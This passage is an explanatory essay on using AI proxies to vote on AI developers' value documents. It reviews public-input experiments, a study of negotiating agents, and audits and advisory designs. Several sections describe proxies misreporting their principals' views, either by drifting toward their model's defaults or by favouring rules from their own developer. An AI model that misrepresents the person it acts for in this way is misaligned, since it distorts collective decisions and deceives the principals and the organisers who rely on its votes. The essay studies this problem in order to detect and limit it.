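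Voting twice makes sense for a few important referendums a year, but not for 400 small ballots a week. Ana could use it for the vote on her trading assistant, review 20 of the others at random, and let the rest stand on her authorisation alone. The organisers could then publish how many votes principals had confirmed alongside the result. People could judge public approval much better from "B won with 6,000 votes, of which voters confirmed 900" than from the total alone.

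## Can AI proxies approve the values of AI systems for people?

Ana's ballot is about how one company's assistant should treat its users. AI developers face larger versions of the same question, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request, and answer them in long documents that they train their models to follow. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the developers' employees write most of this material, with some outside consultation.

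A developer could instead draft the rules and ask the public to approve them. Few people would read a draft as long as Claude's constitution, which is 84 pages. But each person's AI proxy could read the draft, compare it with the information it has about that person, and vote. The proxies could also propose amendments. AI Frontiers points out that a popular idea can fail on a yes-or-no ballot because of a small flaw in its wording, and its supporters may then wait years for another chance.

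A vote like this has a different purpose from most of Ana's 400 small ballots. In those, the organisers need a decision, and her authorisation is enough for her proxy's vote to count. A developer that asks the public to approve its model's values also wants to be able to say that the public endorses them, but a proxy can vote for an 84-page document without its principal having considered any of it.

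### How developers have sought public input

*Positive Alignment* describes an early experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,000 people to draft principles for a language model, and then fine-tuned a model on the result. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries instead ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. Its internal reviewers adopted some of these, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

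Anthropic has mostly consulted experts and communities. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed Claude's constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that the document does not come "from the governed". Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes later discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions might inform the constitution.

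*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, a scale from 1969, to describe how much power such exercises give people. At the bottom, organisers stage participation to legitimise a decision they have already made. In the middle, where OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's discussions belong, they inform or consult people but don't have to act on the answers. At the top, citizens share or hold the power to decide. A proxy vote could be on any of these rungs, depending on whether a "no" would stop the developer from using the rules.

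Beltoft and colleagues also point out that whoever designs the process makes choices that nobody has authorised yet. In a proxy vote, a developer could choose the draft, the wording of the question and the software that answers it.

### The pluralistic agents study

The most direct test of proxies for this purpose comes from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person's views in a group of five. Another model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy after the first round and revises it after each later round.

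The researchers first had agents write rules for swarms of AI agents on behalf of simulated people (language models with invented life stories). The agents agreed too easily, and the Policy Writer stopped at the earliest point it could in all 1,000 discussions. The simulated people gave their own group's rules an average of 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, but they also gave 3.97 to rules from a group in which they had no agent. Like these rules, a constitution is largely a list of general principles, so proxies might approve almost any sensible draft.

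To create real disagreement, the researchers switched to budgets. Each group had to divide 100% of a budget among four priorities. For cybersecurity, one priority was better defences and another was making companies pay when people use their AI for attacks. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one its person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

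If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later in each round or ran on Claude Opus 5. Agents on Mistral Large had less influence than those on any of the other four models. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference to its influence.

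Anthis and colleagues report the size of these effects for a second experiment, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models. A group's budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes if that person had an agent in the group. Each extra ten words per message brought the budget another 0.36 points closer, and each step down the ten-point scale of cooperativeness brought it 0.34 points closer. An agent that wrote 100 words per message instead of 5 would therefore bring the budget about 3.4 points closer, and an agent at the bottom of the cooperativeness scale would bring it about 3.1 points closer than one at the top. Each gain is about half the benefit of having an agent.

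If proxies negotiated amendments before voting, people who knew how to instruct their proxies would get more of what they wanted. That skill wouldn't matter if each proxy only cast one vote on a fixed text. Fixed message lengths and a rotating speaking order would remove some of the advantage. But rules can't easily make a proxy cooperate, and some people have good reason to want a proxy that resists compromise.

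The study tests negotiation rather than approval. The agents were told that they "cannot accept or reject proposals" for the person, though they could say what the person would probably accept. The Policy Writer, which represented nobody, wrote the final budget.

### What people thought of their agents

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three ways of contributing to a budget. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone from that interview and four invented ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

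Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire, and the 82% from one about whether the procedure was fair and ethical. The three averages above would instead give 0.8 / 1.5, or 53%. The table shows how far each process scored above the single AI, in standardised units.

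| Measure | Agent | Taking part directly | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the discussion | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

(The rounded fairness scores would give 83%.) The result ranges from 40% to 82% depending on the measure, and none of these figures is the share of a person's views that an agent represented. The difference in fairness between having an agent and taking part directly was not statistically significant.

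No humans deliberated with each other in any of the three processes. Participants who "took part directly" were each the only person in a group of software agents, and some found it hard to keep up. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried. The study therefore can't show how proxies compare with a citizens' assembly.

The ratings also don't show that participants endorsed the budgets, because someone can think a procedure was fair and still reject the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed 181 participants decisions on three workplace policies, along with other participants' recorded experiences and predicted views. Exploring this material raised the perceived legitimacy of the decisions, even though everyone encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences.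 It is good for a democracy when people accept decisions they disagree with, but a developer could not count those people as supporters of the decisions.

Most of Anthis and colleagues' participants agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part directly, so people seem to value something besides accuracy in direct participation. One person felt they had "no agency in the discussion", despite having been interviewed. People also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part directly, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 with an agent.

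Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could be especially useful when a decision depends on information that companies and governments can't share with the public. For instance, a developer might let proxies read confidential results from its security tests. Their objections would then be better informed, but if a proxy's reason for approving a rule were secret, Ana couldn't check it or adopt it as her own.

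### When the proxy runs on the model being judged

In the human study, the agents and the Policy Writer all ran on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The topics included whether AI companies should pay for cyberattacks carried out with their models and pay higher taxes. The study provides no evidence that Gemini favoured Google, but it did not test for this. If the budgets had been binding, Google would have supplied every representative in a negotiation over its own costs. A human agent who acted for both sides without the principal's informed consent would breach the duty of loyalty.

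A developer benefits when the public approves its draft, because it avoids retraining its models and can claim public support. It doesn't have to tamper with anyone's proxy to get that approval. Anthropic says that Claude uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses and examples of responses that fit the document's values. A proxy built on Claude would therefore be assessing a text that had already shaped what it treats as a good answer. Earlier models also helped write the text, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

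The effect could be strongest on questions about AI systems themselves. The code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 rejects the idea of AI welfare, according to Harvard Gazette, while Claude's constitution calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". Suppose people vote on whether an assistant may end an abusive conversation for its own sake. Ana has never thought about this, so her proxy has to predict her view. A model trained on Microsoft's code might well predict "no" and one trained on Claude's constitution "yes", so her vote would depend on which company's software she used.

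A milder version of the problem occurred when OpenAI measured people's agreement with its Model Spec, because it used its own model to decide which answers the Spec favours. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, and that a different base model could change the results. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than from the rules people were supposed to be assessing.

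The conflict matters much less when the principal has given clear instructions. If Ana says "vote against any rule that lets an assistant refuse a legal order", a model trained on the opposite rule can still vote as she asks. Training a model on a document also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, has said he would not claim that Claude follows its constitution 100% of the time. Researchers could measure the bias by having proxies vote for the same principals on two sets of rules, their own developer's and a competitor's, with the company names removed. If the proxies approved their own developer's rules more often than proxies built on other models did, the conflict would be affecting votes.

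### When many proxies make the same mistake

A conflict of interest can distort a single proxy's vote. When many proxies run on the same model, it can also change the overall result, even if the proxies are mostly accurate.

Suppose 1,000 people vote by proxy on a rule that 540 of them oppose and 460 support. In the first case, every proxy has a 20% chance of getting its principal's view wrong, whichever side the principal is on. The expected votes are:

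against: (540 × 0.8) + (460 × 0.2) = 524

for: (460 × 0.8) + (540 × 0.2) = 476

The rule is defeated, as it should be. Errors on one side mostly cancel errors on the other, so they shrink the majority without reversing it. (With only 1,000 voters, bad luck could still reverse the result about 3% of the time. With a million, it practically never would.)

In the second case, the model default favours the rule. All the supporters' proxies vote correctly, but 20% of the opponents' proxies vote for the default instead:

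against: 540 × 0.8 = 432

for: 460 + (540 × 0.2) = 568

Now the rule passes easily, even though 89% of the votes are correct (all but 108 of the 1,000), compared with 80% in the first case. A developer that chose between the two sets of proxies by accuracy would pick the set that gets the result wrong. Just 41 misrepresented opponents would be enough to pass the rule by 501 to 499, with almost 96% of the votes correct. Adding more voters wouldn't help, because the errors would grow in proportion.

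The second case assumes that errors lean towards the model's default. Language models acting as trustees drifted towards their defaults on contested policies, and the opinions that Habermolt's agents wrote without their users were unusually alike. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's tendencies as they debated. If the developer has trained the model on the rule being voted on, the default probably favours that rule, so the conflict of interest determines which way the shared errors lean.

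Shared errors can also silence a minority even when they don't change which side has the majority. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) argues that a society should sometimes withhold consent from an option that most people accept, for instance if it disproportionately harms a minority. Under one of the paper's rules, a group that makes up a fraction *g* of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − *g* of all the options to it.

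On Ana's ballot, people who rank option C last prefer two of the three options to it, so they can block C if they make up more than a third of the voters. If 350 of 1,000 people find refusals unacceptable and rank C last, C is blocked. But if the proxies of just 17 of them wrongly report that they would accept C, only 333 objectors remain, slightly less than a third, and the minority can no longer block C, even if the majority's proxies are all right.

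### Independent proxies, recusal and mixed models

To avoid a conflict of interest, both the organisation that runs the proxies and the model they use have to be independent of the developer. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) objects that one company now trains a model, owns the infrastructure and revises the rules for using it. The article calls for civil society to build alternatives that let people leave and take their data with them. A charity that ran Ana's proxy would have no reason to please the developer, but if it rented the developer's model, it would also get whatever that model had learned from the rules on the ballot.

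Recusal deals with this more directly. When a ballot concerns one developer's rules, proxies built on that developer's models would stand aside, and each principal's notes would go to a different model. This should be a minimum requirement for any binding vote, but it isn't sufficient. The replacement may come from a competitor that would gain from expensive restrictions on its rival. And on some questions, such as whether AI companies should pay for damage from cyberattacks, every commercial developer has much the same interest, so no commercial model is clearly neutral.

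Organisers could also divide the proxies among several models so that one model's default can't decide the result, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each serve a fifth of the people in the earlier example. If only one of them casts the default vote for 20% of the opponents it serves, about 22 votes change and the rule still fails, 518 to 482. If two models do this, about 43 votes change and the rule passes, 503 to 497.

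There is some evidence that different AI models make similar errors, which would limit the benefit of using a mixture of models as proxies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Although three different companies built the models, their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as explanations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if they share a developer or a basic design. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so mixing models may become less useful as they improve. Neither paper tested predictions of individuals' political views, where errors may overlap less, so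 organisers should measure the overlap before relying on a mixture.

Mixing models can also make people's influence unequal if the proxies negotiate. In Anthis and colleagues' simulations, a person represented by Mistral Large had less influence than one represented by Claude Opus 5. The differences within the Gemini family were much smaller, at most 1.3 points. Organisers who want equal influence would therefore prefer similar models, but these are more likely to share errors. They could avoid this trade-off by letting people or a neutral body settle the amendments and using the mixture of models only to vote on the final text.

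### Audits against direct votes

An audit can detect shared errors whatever their cause. The organisers would pick some principals at random, ask them to vote for themselves, and compare their votes with their proxies' votes. As in Ana's own reviews of her proxy, people should vote before they see their proxies' choices. In the system that Fulay and colleagues tested on workplace policies, participants also vote first, then see the software's prediction of their view and can use a control to disagree with it.

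The audit has to report the direction of the errors as well as their number. In a random sample of 200 people from the example above, about 108 would oppose the rule. If the errors were random, the audit would find about 22 opponents whose proxies had voted for the rule and 18 supporters whose proxies had voted against it. If the proxies leaned towards the default, it would find the same 22 opponents but no such supporters. The second pattern would be a good reason to cancel the result and ask everyone directly, even though it includes fewer errors.

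The Collective Intelligence Project is developing related tests. It gives language models a description of a demographic group and compares the models' predictions with surveys of thousands of people across 70 countries. These tests could reveal that a model consistently misjudges a country or an age group. They can't replace an audit of individual proxies, because a model that predicts a group's views accurately can still misjudge its members.

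Audits have practical limits. People who reply may differ from those who don't, and the organisers would have to ask about something shorter than an 84-page document. OpenAI's method of showing people specific answers from a model is easier to understand than a list of principles, but OpenAI concedes that turning views about particular conversations into a general rule is "not an exact science". The audit could ask about both the rule and a few cases it would affect.

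### Advisory proxies

The safest option is to use proxies only as advisers that find objections and suggest amendments, and to leave approval to people. Anthis and colleagues similarly recommend agents that amplify human input instead of replacing it.

Several proposals would give the decision to a group of citizens. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by developers, researchers and the public. Companies could still train their models on other rules, but would lose access to certain federal contracts. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Most people would not sit on either body, so their proxies could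 be useful for sending objections to its members, provided the members could check those objections with the people concerned.

The members would have to think for themselves, though. Beltoft and colleagues simulated a process in which citizens propose changes to a constitution and a smaller body reviews them. The constitution remained stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the reviewers acted in good faith. But if the reviewers all relied on the same model, they could act in good faith and still make the same mistake.

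A developer can ignore advisory proxies and then advertise the consultation. Publishing the proxies' objections and requiring the developer to answer each common one would make this harder. Beltoft and colleagues go further, proposing that a constitution mark some of its provisions as contested and print the minority's version beside the main one. To qualify, a disagreement must be about values rather than facts, belong to an identifiable group and persist after informed discussion. Proxies can't establish all of this, but they could identify disagreements worth investigating.

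This use of proxies is also less vulnerable to errors the proxies share. When the default shifted 108 votes in the example, opposition to the rule fell from 540 to 432, which was enough to turn a defeat into an approval in a binding vote. But an advisory report showing 432 objections from 1,000 people would still be a strong reason to ask the public directly before calling the rule settled.
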